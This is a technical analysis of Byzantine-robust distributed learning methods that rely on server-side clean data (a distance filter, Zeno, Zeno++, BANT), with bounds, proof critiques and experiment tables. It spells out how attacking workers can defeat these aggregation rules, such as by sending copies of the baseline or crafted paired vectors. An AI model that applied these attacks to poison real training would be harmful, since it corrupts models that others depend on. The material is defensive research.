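$$G-\nabla F=\sum_{j\in V}w_j\,(g_j-\bar g_0)+(\bar g_0-\nabla F).$$

Every accepted vector lies within $\xi\|\bar g_0\|$ of the baseline, and $\|\bar g_0\|$ is at most $\|\bar g_0-\nabla F\|+\|\nabla F\|$. The triangle inequality therefore gives Cao and Lai's Lemma 1:

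$$\|G-\nabla F\|\le(1+\xi)\,\|\bar g_0-\nabla F\|+\xi\,\|\nabla F\| .$$

This inequality makes no use of honest workers. It allows for every accepted vector lying at the edge of the ball, on the side farthest from $\nabla F$, so the bound is the same with 500 honest workers as with none. It is also larger than the bound for ignoring the workers and using $\bar g_0$ alone, which is $\|\bar g_0-\nabla F\|$. Every later bound is derived from this inequality, so none of them can improve with the workers' samples.

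### Theorem 1 and its error floor

One exact gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance $r$ by at most $\sqrt{1+\eta^2M^2-\eta c}$, and an error in the gradient adds at most $\eta$ times its own length. Combining this with the two bounds above, and using $\|\nabla F\|\le Mr$, gives

$$r_t\le\left(\sqrt{1+\eta^2M^2-\eta c}+\eta K\right)r_{t-1}+4\eta(1+\xi)\Delta_1,\qquad K=8\Delta_2+\xi(8\Delta_2+M).$$

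Write $1-\rho_1$ for the factor in brackets. If $\rho_1$ is positive, repeating the inequality over $t$ rounds gives Theorem 1:

$$r_t\le(1-\rho_1)^t\,r_0+\frac{4\eta(1+\xi)\Delta_1}{\rho_1}.$$

The starting distance shrinks exponentially, and what remains is the error floor. As the step size goes to zero, $\rho_1/\eta$ rises towards $c/2-K$, so the smallest floor the theorem can give is

$$\frac{8(1+\xi)\,\Delta_1}{c-2K}.$$

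Since $\Delta_1$ is proportional to $\sigma_1\sqrt{d/N_A}$, so is the floor, as long as $K$ stays well below $c/2$.

Training on the auxiliary data alone corresponds to $\xi=0$, for which the same proof gives a floor of $8\Delta_1/(c-16\Delta_2)$. Any positive $\xi$ raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. When $\Delta_2$ is negligible, setting $\xi=c/(4M)$, half its largest permitted value, slightly more than doubles the floor.

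A better proof could improve the constants but not the rate. Chen and colleagues note that $\sqrt{d/N}$ is the best possible error from $N$ clean samples when the parameters have no special structure. If every worker may be Byzantine, their messages may contain no information, leaving the server with only its $N_A$ samples. So no method can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ for an arbitrary number of attackers. A better guarantee has to assume something about the honest fraction $\alpha$, as Zhao and Wan do in the method that removes the $\sqrt d$.

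### What the constants demand

The theorem is empty unless $\rho_1$ is positive, that is, unless $\sqrt{1+\eta^2M^2-\eta c}<1-\eta K$. Squaring both sides gives $2K<c-\eta(M^2-K^2)$, so $K$ must be below $c/2$. In full, the condition is

$$8\Delta_2+\xi(8\Delta_2+M)<\frac c2 .$$

This is where the limit $c/(2M)$ on $\xi$ comes from. Cao and Lai exceeded that limit in their regression test. With their $\xi$ and a step size of $c/(2M^2)$, the factor $1-\rho_1$ is at least 1.0013, so the theorem's bound on the distance would grow every round, rising by 20% over the 140 rounds that the filter took in that test.

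Part of the restriction on $\xi$ comes from a loose step in the proof. Strong convexity allows $2\eta c$ under the square root where Cao and Lai have $\eta c$. Using $2\eta c$ would double the limit on $\xi$ to $c/M$, or 0.01 in the regression test, which is still far below the value they used.

The term $8\Delta_2$ limits the number of clean samples. Even at $\xi=0$, $\Delta_2$ must be below $c/16$. For linear regression with independent standard normal features and noise of variance 1, Chen and colleagues work out the constants: $c=M=1$ and $\sigma_2=\sqrt8$. With many samples per parameter $M_+$ is also close to 1, and the condition becomes

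$$\frac{N_A}{d}>4096\left(\log18-\log\sqrt8+\frac12\log\frac{N_A}{d}\right),$$

which holds only above about 28,600 clean samples per parameter. A regression with 20 parameters would need more than 570,000 clean samples, and Cao and Lai used 1,000. A model the size of the MNIST network would need about 730 million. Regression with $M=c$ is also the easiest case, since the requirement grows at least as fast as $(M/c)^2$. The tail condition on $\Delta_2$ alone takes about 67 clean samples per parameter in the same regression problem, and their test had 50.

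Training on the auxiliary data alone needs far fewer samples than these numbers imply, because the proof is loose. For the same normal features, ordinary least squares on the clean samples has an expected squared error of exactly $d/(N_A-d-1)$. With 20 parameters and 1,000 samples, the typical error is 0.14. Theorem 1 gives the right rate but no guarantee for any of Cao and Lai's experiments.

### With a fixed clean set, training ends at the auxiliary-only solution

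If the server uses the same clean samples throughout training and $\xi$ is below 1, training with the filter converges to the same point as training on the auxiliary data alone, as outlined in the previous section. The full proof below, which is not from any of the papers discussed here, also gives the speed of convergence.

Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the average loss on the auxiliary dataset, so that its gradient is the baseline $\bar g_0$. Suppose the curvature of $\phi$ lies between $c_A>0$ and $M_A$. Let $\theta_A$ be the minimiser of $\phi$, and take a step size $\eta\le1/M_A$.

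1. The average $G$ lies in the acceptance ball, so $\|G-\bar g_0\|\le\xi\|\bar g_0\|$. Expanding the square of the left side gives
$$2\langle G,\bar g_0\rangle\ge\|G\|^2+(1-\xi^2)\|\bar g_0\|^2 .$$
The inner product is positive, which makes $-G$ a descent direction for $\phi$.

2. Smoothness gives $\phi(\theta-\eta G)\le\phi(\theta)-\eta\langle\bar g_0,G\rangle+\tfrac12M_A\eta^2\|G\|^2$. Substituting the inequality from step 1,
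$$\phi(\theta-\eta G)\le\phi(\theta)-\tfrac\eta2(1-\xi^2)\|\bar g_0\|^2-\tfrac\eta2(1-\eta M_A)\|G\|^2 .$$
Since $\eta M_A\le1$, dropping the last term keeps the inequality true.

3. Strong convexity gives $\|\bar g_0\|^2\ge2c_A\,(\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta_A))$, and therefore
$$\phi(\theta_t)-\phi(\theta_A)\le\bigl(1-\eta c_A(1-\xi^2)\bigr)\bigl(\phi(\theta_{t-1})-\phi(\theta_A)\bigr).$$

The gap shrinks exponentially, so the parameters converge to $\theta_A$ whatever the honest and Byzantine workers send, even if the attackers know the clean samples. Attackers can still slow training. At $\xi=0.2667$, the guaranteed convergence rate is 93% of the rate with no workers, but at $\xi=0.975$, the value in the 2018 test, it is 5%.

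Optimisation researchers have studied the same inequality under the name "relative error". *On Solving Minimization and Min-Max Problems by First-Order Methods with Relative Error* (2025) includes the geometric fact behind step 1, that the angle between the true gradient and an estimate with relative error $\xi<1$ has cosine at least $\sqrt{1-\xi^2}$. Vernimmen and Glineur (2025), in *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions*, prove convergence to a minimiser for every relative error below 1 without assuming strong convexity. They allow steps up to $2/((1+\xi)M_A)$ and show that longer steps can fail.

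The end point also yields the error rate directly. Strong convexity of the auxiliary loss implies

$$\|\theta_A-\theta^*\|\le\frac{\|\bar g_0(\theta^*)\|}{c_A},$$

and the typical length of $\bar g_0(\theta^*)$ is $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/N_A}$, with $\Sigma$ taken at $\theta^*$. Since $\theta^*$ does not depend on the clean samples, the simple variance calculation is enough and the covering argument becomes unnecessary. In the regression problem with normal features, 20 parameters and 1,000 clean samples, $c_A$ is about 0.74 and the bound is about 0.19. The actual typical error is 0.14.

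Theorem 1 requires a much smaller $\xi$ because its proof shows that the distance to the optimum shrinks in every round, while this proof tracks the loss. An accepted step can lower the loss and still move the parameters further from the minimiser. For small steps, this can happen once $\xi$ exceeds $2\sqrt{cM}/(c+M)$, which is 0.198 when $M/c=100$. De Klerk, Glineur and Taylor (2017), in *Worst-case convergence analysis of gradient and Newton methods*, derive the same limit on the relative error when the algorithm picks the best step length in each round. For a fixed step length, their theorem guarantees that the distance shrinks only if the relative error is at most $2c/(M+c)$, or 0.0198 here. At $\xi=0.2667$, attackers may therefore push the parameters away from $\theta_A$ for a while, even though the clean loss keeps falling.

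### Why the experiments still showed gains

The proof leaves room in three ways for the gains over auxiliary-only training that Cao and Lai reported.

Training stopped before it converged. The timing test counted the rounds needed to reach a loss of 1.9. The simulated data contain noise of variance 1, so if the loss is a mean squared error, even the true parameters would leave a loss of about 1. The comparison therefore measures how quickly training progresses before it converges.

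Another is that the server may have drawn new clean samples in every round, as the journal pseudocode has it. There is then no single $\theta_A$. For a loss with the same curvature $c$ in every direction and an independent clean set each round, auxiliary-only training ends with a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta c}{2-\eta c}}\cdot\frac1c\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N_A}} .$$

With $\eta c=0.1$, this is 23% of the error with a fixed set, because the noise averages out over about 19 clean sets. Honest gradients can reduce the noise further, so workers can lower the final error in this setting. They have little chance to in the regression test, though, because the server rejects nearly all honest gradients near the optimum.

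The proof also requires the clean samples to determine every parameter. Cao and Lai's image tests used 200 clean images, but the MNIST model had 784 pixel weights. An auxiliary loss built from 200 samples is flat in at least 584 of the 784 directions, unless the server adds a penalty on large weights. The filter still reduces the clean loss, but many different models reach the same value, and the workers can influence which one training produces.

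This influence is limited. Suppose the best parameters are (1, 1), but the loss on the clean samples is $\frac12(\theta_1-1)^2$, which depends only on the first parameter. Training starts at (0, 0), where the baseline gradient is (−1, 0). A vector in the acceptance ball can change $\theta_2$ by at most $\xi/\sqrt{1-\xi^2}$ times as much as it changes $\theta_1$. At $\xi=0.2667$ and with small steps, $\theta_2$ can therefore change by at most 0.28 before $\theta_1$ reaches 1, where the baseline is zero and the model stops. An attacker can use all of this change to move $\theta_2$ in the wrong direction. The server rejects an honest worker's population gradient (−1, −1) at the start because it is at distance 1 from the baseline.

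### When $d$ overstates the noise

The bound $\sigma^2d$ treats all coordinates as equally noisy. When most of the noise lies in a few directions, the trace is much smaller. The ratio

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

is the effective dimension. It lies between 1 and $d$, and the baseline's typical error is $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}d_{\text{eff}}/N_A}$. If the MNIST network had noise of variance 1 in 1,000 directions and none in the others, the error from 50 clean images would be 4.5 instead of 22.6. If the variance in the $k$-th noisiest direction were $1/k$, the trace would be 10.7 and the error 0.46.

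The bound in Theorem 1 does not get smaller under such a pattern, because the covering argument uses the scale of the noisiest direction for all $d$ directions. With variances of $1/k$, this alone would overstate the error by a factor of 49.

A low effective dimension reduces the server's error, but the workers' data can reduce it further by the same factor as before. Honest gradients contain the same kind of noise, so pooling the 18,000 samples of the 150 honest workers would still divide the error by 19, from 0.46 to about 0.024. The absolute gain is smaller, however, and training on the auxiliary data alone may already be good enough.

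Nor does small gradient noise always mean a small error in the trained model. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at the optimum, then $\theta_A-\theta^*$ is approximately $-H^{-1}\bar g_0(\theta^*)$. A direction with little noise but also little curvature can therefore still end up with a large error. In linear regression with noise of variance 1, $\Sigma$ equals $H$. When $N_A$ is much larger than $d$, the expected excess loss of auxiliary-only training is then about

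$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)}{2N_A}=\frac{d}{2N_A},$$

however unevenly the noise is spread. All $d$ parameters count in full, unless the server stops early or penalises large weights.

Chen and colleagues mention that a method may also improve on the $\sqrt d$ factor by exploiting structure in the true parameters, for instance if most of them are zero. The distance filter does not use such structure.

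### When the server knows a limit on the attackers

Cao and Lai prove a tighter result for the capped version, where the limit $p$ on the number of attackers leaves at most $m-p$ workers in the average. Let $w$ be the largest share of the samples in this average that attackers can claim as theirs, and let $S$ be the number of samples behind the honest vectors and the baseline. Apart from constants and logarithms, Theorem 2 bounds the gradient error near the optimum by

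$$(1-w)\sqrt{\frac dS}+w\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ appears because the proof treats each surviving attacker as no worse than the worst honest worker. The final error is again of this order divided by $c$. The quantity $\xi M$ no longer appears, so the theorem sets no upper limit on $\xi$. But it assumes that the test accepts every honest worker, and a fixed $\xi$ below 1 cannot ensure this near the optimum.

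When $p$ is at least half of $m$, attackers can fill all $m-p$ places. Then $w$ is close to 1 and the bound is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, the error of a single honest worker. Adding workers does not reduce this bound, and it is better than $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ only if each worker has more samples than the server. In the regression test, the server and each worker had 1,000 samples, so even as published, the theorem gives no better rate there than training on the auxiliary data alone.

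The proof uses distance from the baseline in place of distance from the population gradient, which also makes the published bound too optimistic. The triangle inequality guarantees only that a surviving attacker lies within about $\sqrt{d/n}+2\sqrt{d/N_A}$ of the population gradient. The table applies both bounds to the running example, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Auxiliary-only training has an error of 22.6 on the same scale.

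| Limit $p$, of 500 workers | Attackers' largest share $w$ | Bound as published | Bound with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 25% | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| 200 | 67% | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| 350 | 99.7% | 14.6 | 59.6 |

With the correction, the capped filter has a better bound than auxiliary-only training only when $p$ is below about 27% of the workers. Rules that rely on an honest majority can also be used in that range.

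A specific attack comes close to the corrected figure for $p=350$. Near the optimum, honest gradients lie about 26.9 from the baseline. Suppose the 350 attackers know the baseline and the population gradient, and all send the same vector, 26.5 from the baseline on the side facing away from the population gradient. If the test accepts the honest gradients, it also accepts these vectors, which are closer to the baseline. The server then keeps 150 of them and no honest gradients. Their average is about 49 from the population gradient, more than twice the error of the baseline alone.

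## Scoring gradients by how far they lower the auxiliary loss

The server can also score a gradient by taking the step a worker proposes and measuring the loss on clean samples before and after. The further the loss falls, the higher the score. An honest gradient can score well even if it lies far from the baseline gradient. This matters late in training, when the distance filter rejects nearly every honest worker.

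### The descent score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, rank workers by a descent score. If a worker sends the vector $u$ when the parameters are $\theta$, its score is

$$\text{Score}(u)=f_r(\theta)-f_r(\theta-\eta u)-\rho\|u\|^2 .$$

Here $f_r$ is the average loss on a batch of $n_r$ clean samples and $\eta$ is the step size. The first two terms estimate how far the step lowers the loss. The last term, with a small positive $\rho$, penalises long vectors, which do more damage if the estimate is wrong. Each round goes as follows:

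1. The server waits until all $m$ workers have sent their vectors.
2. It then draws $n_r$ fresh clean samples, so that Byzantine workers cannot tailor their vectors to them.
3. It scores all the vectors and averages the $m-b$ with the highest scores, where $b$ is at least the number $q$ of Byzantine workers.
4. It takes a step of size $\eta$ along that average, without adding a gradient of its own.

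The theorem assumes that an honest worker's gradient has total variance at most $V$ and expected squared length at most $G$. If $\eta\le1/M$ and $\rho$ is large enough to offset any downward curvature in the loss, Xie and colleagues claim that the average $\bar u$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\theta-\eta\bar u)-F(\theta)\le-\frac\eta2\|\nabla F\|^2+\frac{\eta(b-q+1)(m-q)V}{(m-b)^2}+\Bigl(\frac{M\eta^2}{2}+\rho\Bigr)G .$$

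Even if the loss is not convex, the average squared length of the population gradient falls to at most $2(b-q+1)(m-q)V/(m-b)^2$ over many rounds with suitably small steps. With $b=q$ this bound is $2V/(m-q)$, twice the variance of the average of all honest gradients.

Setting $b$ too high substantially increases the error. The table gives the square root of this limit for the running example, where $V$ is 212 and 350 of the 500 workers are Byzantine. On the same scale, the baseline gradient from 50 clean images has an error of 22.6.

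| $b$ | Vectors kept | Limit on the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 150 | 1.7 |
| 360 | 140 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 100 | 18.0 |
| 450 | 50 | 50.7 |

Most of this increase comes from the proof, which allows for the score keeping the noisiest honest gradients. An average of 100 honest gradients picked at random would be off by only about 1.5. Setting $b$ below $q$ is more dangerous, because the server then keeps more vectors than there are honest workers, so at least $q-b$ of them always come from attackers.

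Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and a small convolutional network. Each worker computed its gradient on 100 images, and the server scored the gradients using 4 images. In one test the faulty workers trained on flipped labels, and in the other they all sent the same negated gradient. With 8 faulty workers and flipped labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. Plain averaging also worked with 8, because the faulty gradients were no larger than the honest ones and partly cancelled against them. With 12 faulty workers sending negated gradients, every method except Zeno diverged. Zeno also made progress when the workers held different data, although in that test the server could draw on the whole dataset.

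Xie and colleagues compared Zeno with averaging, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, but not with auxiliary-only training. The workers went through the training set once every 25 rounds, so the server used 100 clean images per pass. Auxiliary-only training could have used the same images.

### Is one scoring sample enough?

The size $n_r$ of the scoring batch does not appear in the theorem. Xie and colleagues conclude that in theory a single clean sample is enough to score the workers, and report that $n_r=1$ still worked against 8 workers with flipped labels. If the theorem were right, one clean image per round would let the server do nearly as well as if it knew which workers were honest.

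Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, found an error in the proof. The proof first shows that the chosen step does well on the scoring batch. It then averages over all the batches the server might have drawn and replaces $f_r$ with the population loss $F$. That replacement is correct for parameters fixed before the draw, but the server chooses its step using the batch, so the loss after the step tends to be lower on that batch than on the population.

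The objection is right, and it undermines the theorem as well as the proof. A small example, which comes from neither paper, shows this. Suppose each sample is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the loss on sample $z$ is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best parameter is 0, and training starts there. One honest worker has 100 samples and two workers are Byzantine. The server uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.0005$, scores vectors with one sample, and keeps only the vector with the best score.

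One attacker sends $-10$, which would move $\theta$ to $+1$, and the other sends $+10$, which would move it to $-1$. If the server draws the sample $+1$, the first attacker's step reduces the loss on that sample from 0.5 to zero. The penalty is only 0.05, and the honest worker's step barely changes the loss, so the first attacker gets the highest score. If the server draws $-1$, the second attacker does, so neither attacker has to know the sample in advance.

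Either way the population loss rises by 0.5, while the theorem's upper bound on the rise is 0.007. The attackers can offer the same two positions in every later round, so $\theta$ always stays at least 1 away from the optimum.

A larger scoring batch helps. If there are enough attackers to cover a fine grid of positions, $\theta$ follows the batch average, which is typically $1/\sqrt{n_r}$ from the optimum. In a model with many parameters, a limited number of attackers cannot cover all positions. For a vector $u$ sent before the batch is drawn, the error in the estimated decrease in loss is roughly $\eta\sigma\|u\|/\sqrt{n_r}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of a single-sample gradient in any direction. With Gaussian noise, the largest such error among 500 vectors of equal length is below about 3.7 times this value in 90% of draws. A corrected theorem would therefore have to include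 $n_r$, but it might depend on the number of parameters only through the length of the vectors.

### From a loss difference to an inner product

Zeno has to evaluate the loss once for every worker. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, avoid this with a first-order approximation. For a small step, the fall in the auxiliary loss is about $\eta$ times the inner product of the worker's vector with the baseline gradient, so the score becomes

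$$\text{Score}(u)\approx\eta\,\langle\bar g_0,u\rangle-\rho\|u\|^2 .$$

The server can now compute $\bar g_0$ once and use it for many workers. Completing the square shows how this score relates to a distance:

$$\eta\,\langle\bar g_0,u\rangle-\rho\|u\|^2=\frac{\eta^2}{4\rho}\|\bar g_0\|^2-\rho\,\Bigl\|u-\frac{\eta}{2\rho}\,\bar g_0\Bigr\|^2 .$$

Ranking by the approximate score is therefore the same as ranking by distance from a stretched copy of the baseline. With Zeno's settings, $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.0005$, the copy is 100 times as long as the baseline. Because the copy is so far away, the direction of a worker's vector affects its rank much more than its exact position does.

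The stretched copy also gets the highest possible score, which is a weakness of the approximation. The original score would usually penalise a step 100 times too long, because the loss rises again after the step overshoots the minimum. The approximation leaves out that curvature, so Zeno++ rescales every vector to the length of the baseline before testing it.

Zeno++ is for asynchronous training, so the server has no other gradients to rank a new one against. It accepts a rescaled gradient $g$ if

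$$\eta\,\langle\bar g_0,g\rangle-\rho\|g\|^2\ge-\eta\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Because $g$ and $\bar g_0$ have equal length, the condition depends only on the angle between them. Its cosine must be at least $\rho/\eta-\varepsilon/\|\bar g_0\|^2$. The server refreshes the baseline in the background, at the latest after every $k$ steps. It does not need to know who sent a gradient or how out of date it is.

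Xie and colleagues used $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.002$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the cosine must be at least $0.02-0.1/\|\bar g_0\|^2$. When the baseline is long, the server accepts almost any vector less than 90 degrees from it. When the baseline is shorter than 0.31, the required cosine falls below $-1$ and the server accepts everything, even an exactly reversed gradient, though rescaling keeps the resulting step short.

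The Zeno++ experiments used CIFAR-10 with 10 workers and 2,500 clean auxiliary images. Byzantine workers sent their gradients multiplied by −10. With 4 Byzantine workers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than ordinary asynchronous training without an attack. With 8, it learned even more slowly but still made progress. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients, while Kardam, an earlier asynchronous filter, rejected nearly 99% of them along with the bad ones. Zeno++ also did much better than training on the auxiliary data alone with a tuned step size, so it benefited from the workers' data.

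### Why an inner product is less noisy than a distance

If a sample's gradient has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, as in the running example, the baseline's squared error is about $\sigma^2d/N_A$. For the MNIST network with $\sigma=1$, this is 509.

An inner product with a fixed unit vector measures the baseline along only one direction. The error in that direction is $\sigma/\sqrt{N_A}$, or 0.14 with 50 clean images, and doesn't depend on the number of model parameters.

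An honest worker's gradient contains noise too. Write $e_0$ for the baseline's noise and $e_j$ for the worker's. Then

$$\langle\bar g_0,g_j\rangle=\|\nabla F\|^2+\langle\nabla F,e_0+e_j\rangle+\langle e_0,e_j\rangle .$$

The two noise vectors come from different samples, so positive and negative products mostly cancel in $\langle e_0,e_j\rangle$. Its average is zero and its typical size is

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_A\,n}} .$$

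For 50 clean images and 120 images per worker, this is about 2.1. By contrast, the squared distance between the two gradients is about 721 near the optimum, because it adds up the squares of both noise vectors, and these squares cannot cancel.

This greatly affects how many honest workers pass. Suppose the server accepts every vector with a positive inner product. If the population gradient has length 3, the average inner product is 9 with a spread of about 2.1, so nearly all honest workers pass and nearly all sign-flipped gradients fail. At length 2, about 97% of honest workers pass. The distance filter, at $\xi=0.56$, needs a length of about 42.

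At the optimum, the inner product has a random sign, so half of the honest workers pass. With 75 of the 150 honest workers accepted, their average has an error of about 1.7, which is still much better than the baseline. Selecting gradients that agree with $e_0$ also pulls the average towards $e_0$, but by only about 0.07.

Zhao and Wan compared the two kinds of rule. For Zeno, they ranked vectors by the first-order score without rescaling, and for the distance filter, they averaged the baseline with the $m-q$ nearest vectors. With 350 attackers among 500 workers on MNIST, training with the distance filter made no useful progress in the first ten rounds and remained well behind Zeno. They attribute this to the score selecting gradients by direction, which may suit the complicated loss of a neural network better than selection by distance.

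High dimension also helps attackers who send short vectors. In the running example, an honest gradient near the optimum is 26.9 from the baseline, while a vector of zeros is 22.6 away. A nearest-vector rule therefore ranks the zero vector above the honest gradient. Ranking by inner product doesn't give the zero vector this advantage.

The same effect can explain part of Zhao and Wan's linear regression tests. Each worker had 100 samples, and the 350 attackers sent short random vectors. All methods did about equally well with 25 parameters, but with 100 or more, neither the distance filter nor Zeno converged properly. If training starts from zero, an honest gradient lies farther from the baseline than an attacker's vector once the model has more than about 110 parameters.

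This calculation does not explain Zeno's failure, because the inner product should still favour honest workers at that point. The length penalty may be responsible, since with 100 parameters, honest vectors are initially more than four times as long as the attackers'.

### What an attacker can do to an inner product

The small error of 2.1 depends on the worker's noise being independent of the baseline's. An attacker who knows the baseline can violate this by sending an exact copy of it. Near the optimum, the copy's inner product with the baseline is about 509, roughly 250 times the typical honest score. If 350 attackers do this and the server keeps the 150 highest-scoring gradients, all 150 are copies of the baseline. The server is then in effect training only on its own 50 images, with the same error of 22.6 as auxiliary-only training.

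An attacker that doesn't know the baseline can do much less damage. If it pushes in one direction where the population gradient is initially zero, its vector passes about half the time. As the model moves away from the optimum, the population gradient grows in the opposite direction, and once it is well above 0.14, the attacker's vector usually fails. Attackers pushing in many directions can do more damage together, but they still have to overcome the opposing gradient in each direction.

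### The term behind Zeno++'s error rate

Zhao and Wan state that Zeno and Zeno++ both have an error of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, and trace this to a term $V_3$ in the first theorem of *Zeno++*. That theorem requires the population loss to satisfy $F(\theta)-F(\theta^*)\le\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2/(2c)$, which follows from strong convexity but also holds for some losses that are not convex. After $T$ accepted steps,

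$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta_T)-F(\theta^*)]\le(1-a\sqrt\eta)^T\,[F(\theta_0)-F(\theta^*)]+\frac{\sqrt\eta}{a}\,O(k^2V_1+V_3+\varepsilon).$$

The squared length of the baseline gradient lies between $V_2$ and $V_1$, and $V_1$ also bounds the squared length of the population gradient. The constant $a$ and the penalty $\rho$ satisfy $\rho\ge a\sqrt\eta\,V_1/(2cV_2)$.

The term $V_3$ bounds the baseline's mean squared error. If the server computes the baseline from all its clean samples, $V_3$ is $\sigma^2d/N_A$ under the noise assumption above, and it adds an excess loss proportional to $d/N_A$. Under strong convexity, distance from the optimum is at most proportional to the square root of excess loss, so $V_3$ adds a distance of order at most $\sqrt{d/N_A}$.

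The full squared error appears because the proof covers any accepted vector, including one aligned with the baseline's noise. The proof also avoids the error in Zeno's, since it makes no assumption about how the accepted vector depends on the clean samples. But the bound is no better when workers are honest. The revised *Zeno++* (2019) adds that the bound holds even if Byzantine messages keep every honest gradient from reaching the server. $T$ counts only the gradients the server accepts, and the paper has no theory of how many that will be.

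Zhao and Wan's reading is generous to the theorem, because $V_1$ does not shrink as the server collects more clean samples. Nor can a smaller step size remove it. After rescaling, $\langle\bar g_0,g\rangle$ is at most $\|\bar g_0\|^2$, so a gradient can pass only if $\rho\le\eta(1+\varepsilon/V_2)$. Combined with the theorem's lower limit on $\rho$, this gives

$$\frac{\sqrt\eta}{a}\ge\frac{V_1}{2c\,(V_2+\varepsilon)} .$$

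In the proof, the expression inside $O(\cdot)$ is at least $V_1/2+V_3+\varepsilon$. If $V_1$ is at least twice $V_2$, the second term of the bound is therefore at least $V_1/(2c)$. But the condition on the loss guarantees an excess loss of at most $V_1/(2c)$ at every point, even before training. In this case, with the constants in its proof, the theorem's bound is no tighter than one that holds without training.

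Zeno's published theorem has no error term for the clean samples because of the mistaken step. Zhao and Wan's rate is a reasonable estimate of what a worst-case proof could show, but the *Zeno* paper does not prove it.

### BANT: weights from the fall in trial loss

Zeno needs $b$ in advance, and then treats every vector it keeps equally. Molodtsov and colleagues replace this cut-off with continuous weights in a method they call BANT. The server keeps one fixed auxiliary dataset, whose average loss $\phi$ they call the trial loss. For each worker's gradient it computes the fall $\Delta_j=\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta-\eta g_j)$, counting a rise as zero. It then updates that worker's weight:

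$$w_j\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,w_j+\beta\,\frac{\Delta_j}{\sum_i\Delta_i} .$$

If every gradient raises the trial loss, the server replaces the fraction with $1/m$.

The momentum parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the weights change. An honest gradient can raise the trial loss by chance, and momentum keeps one such round from erasing the worker's weight. Momentum also lets an attacker behave well, build up weight and then attack. BANT therefore adds an indicator that excludes any gradient that raises the trial loss in the current round, whatever the worker's weight.

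Suppose three workers start with equal weights and $\beta=0.5$. The first worker's gradient lowers the trial loss by 0.3, the second's lowers it by 0.1, and the third's raises it by 0.2. Their new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The server uses only the first two gradients, but the third worker carries its weight of 0.17 into the next round.

The convergence proof for BANT assumes that the trial loss is convex. If it is, every step of the method lowers the trial loss or leaves the model where it is. Molodtsov and colleagues also propose two variants:

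- AutoBANT chooses the weights by minimising the trial loss after the combined step, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Its proof does not need convexity.
- SimBANT compares predictions instead of losses. In the heart-recording tests, a worker gets more weight if the model after its step makes similar predictions on the trial data to a model the server has trained itself. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the comparison is with the correct labels.

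The bound for BANT has four parts. Let $V$ now be the variance of an honest worker's gradient around its own average. For a small enough step size, the average squared length of the population gradient over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\beta}\cdot\frac{\phi(\theta_0)-\min\phi}{\eta T}+6M\eta V+3\delta_1+4\zeta(N_A).$$

The first term vanishes as training continues, and the second shrinks with the step size. The third, $\delta_1$, measures how much honest workers' data differ from one another, and more training does not remove it. The last, $\zeta$, comes from judging gradients on a finite trial dataset. In AutoBANT's bound, the first term lacks the factor $1/(\alpha\beta)$, a variance term is divided by the number of honest workers, and $2\zeta$ replaces $4\zeta$. The bound also includes an error term for solving the weight problem only approximately.

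Molodtsov and colleagues describe $\zeta$ as of order $1/N_A$, up to logarithms, which omits the number of parameters. But $\zeta$ must bound the squared difference between the trial gradient and the gradient it estimates, and at any fixed point this squared difference averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/N_A$. Under the running example's noise assumption, $\zeta$ must therefore be at least 509. The last part of BANT's bound then allows a population gradient of length 45, and AutoBANT's allows 32. The baseline's error is 22.6, so neither bound shows an advantage over auxiliary-only training in this example.

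The trial dataset is fixed, so a complete bound would also have to hold at every point training might reach, as in the analysis of the distance filter.

### Tests of BANT on photographs and heart recordings

Molodtsov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 data split among 10 workers. The server had 500 trial images. Two of the attacks were designed to get past defences. In inner-product manipulation, attackers send the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.5. In "A Little Is Enough", they shift their vectors by an amount within the normal spread. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 10. The plain column shows results for training with Adam, a common optimiser, and no defence.

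| Attack | Attackers of 10 | Plain | Zeno, $b=3$ | BANT | AutoBANT | SimBANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Sign flip | 4 | 62.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| A Little Is Enough | 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Label flip | 5 | 20.7 | 15.6 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Random vectors | 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 86.5 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 5 | 83.2 | 10.0 | 75.1 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
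| Sign flip | 6 | 10.0 | 41.0 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 62.3 |

BANT lowers accuracy by about four points when no workers attack. It also did worse than undefended training against five workers using inner-product manipulation. When five attackers send −0.5 times the honest average, the overall average shrinks to a quarter of its normal length but keeps its direction, so undefended training still moves the right way, while seven attackers reverse the average's direction.

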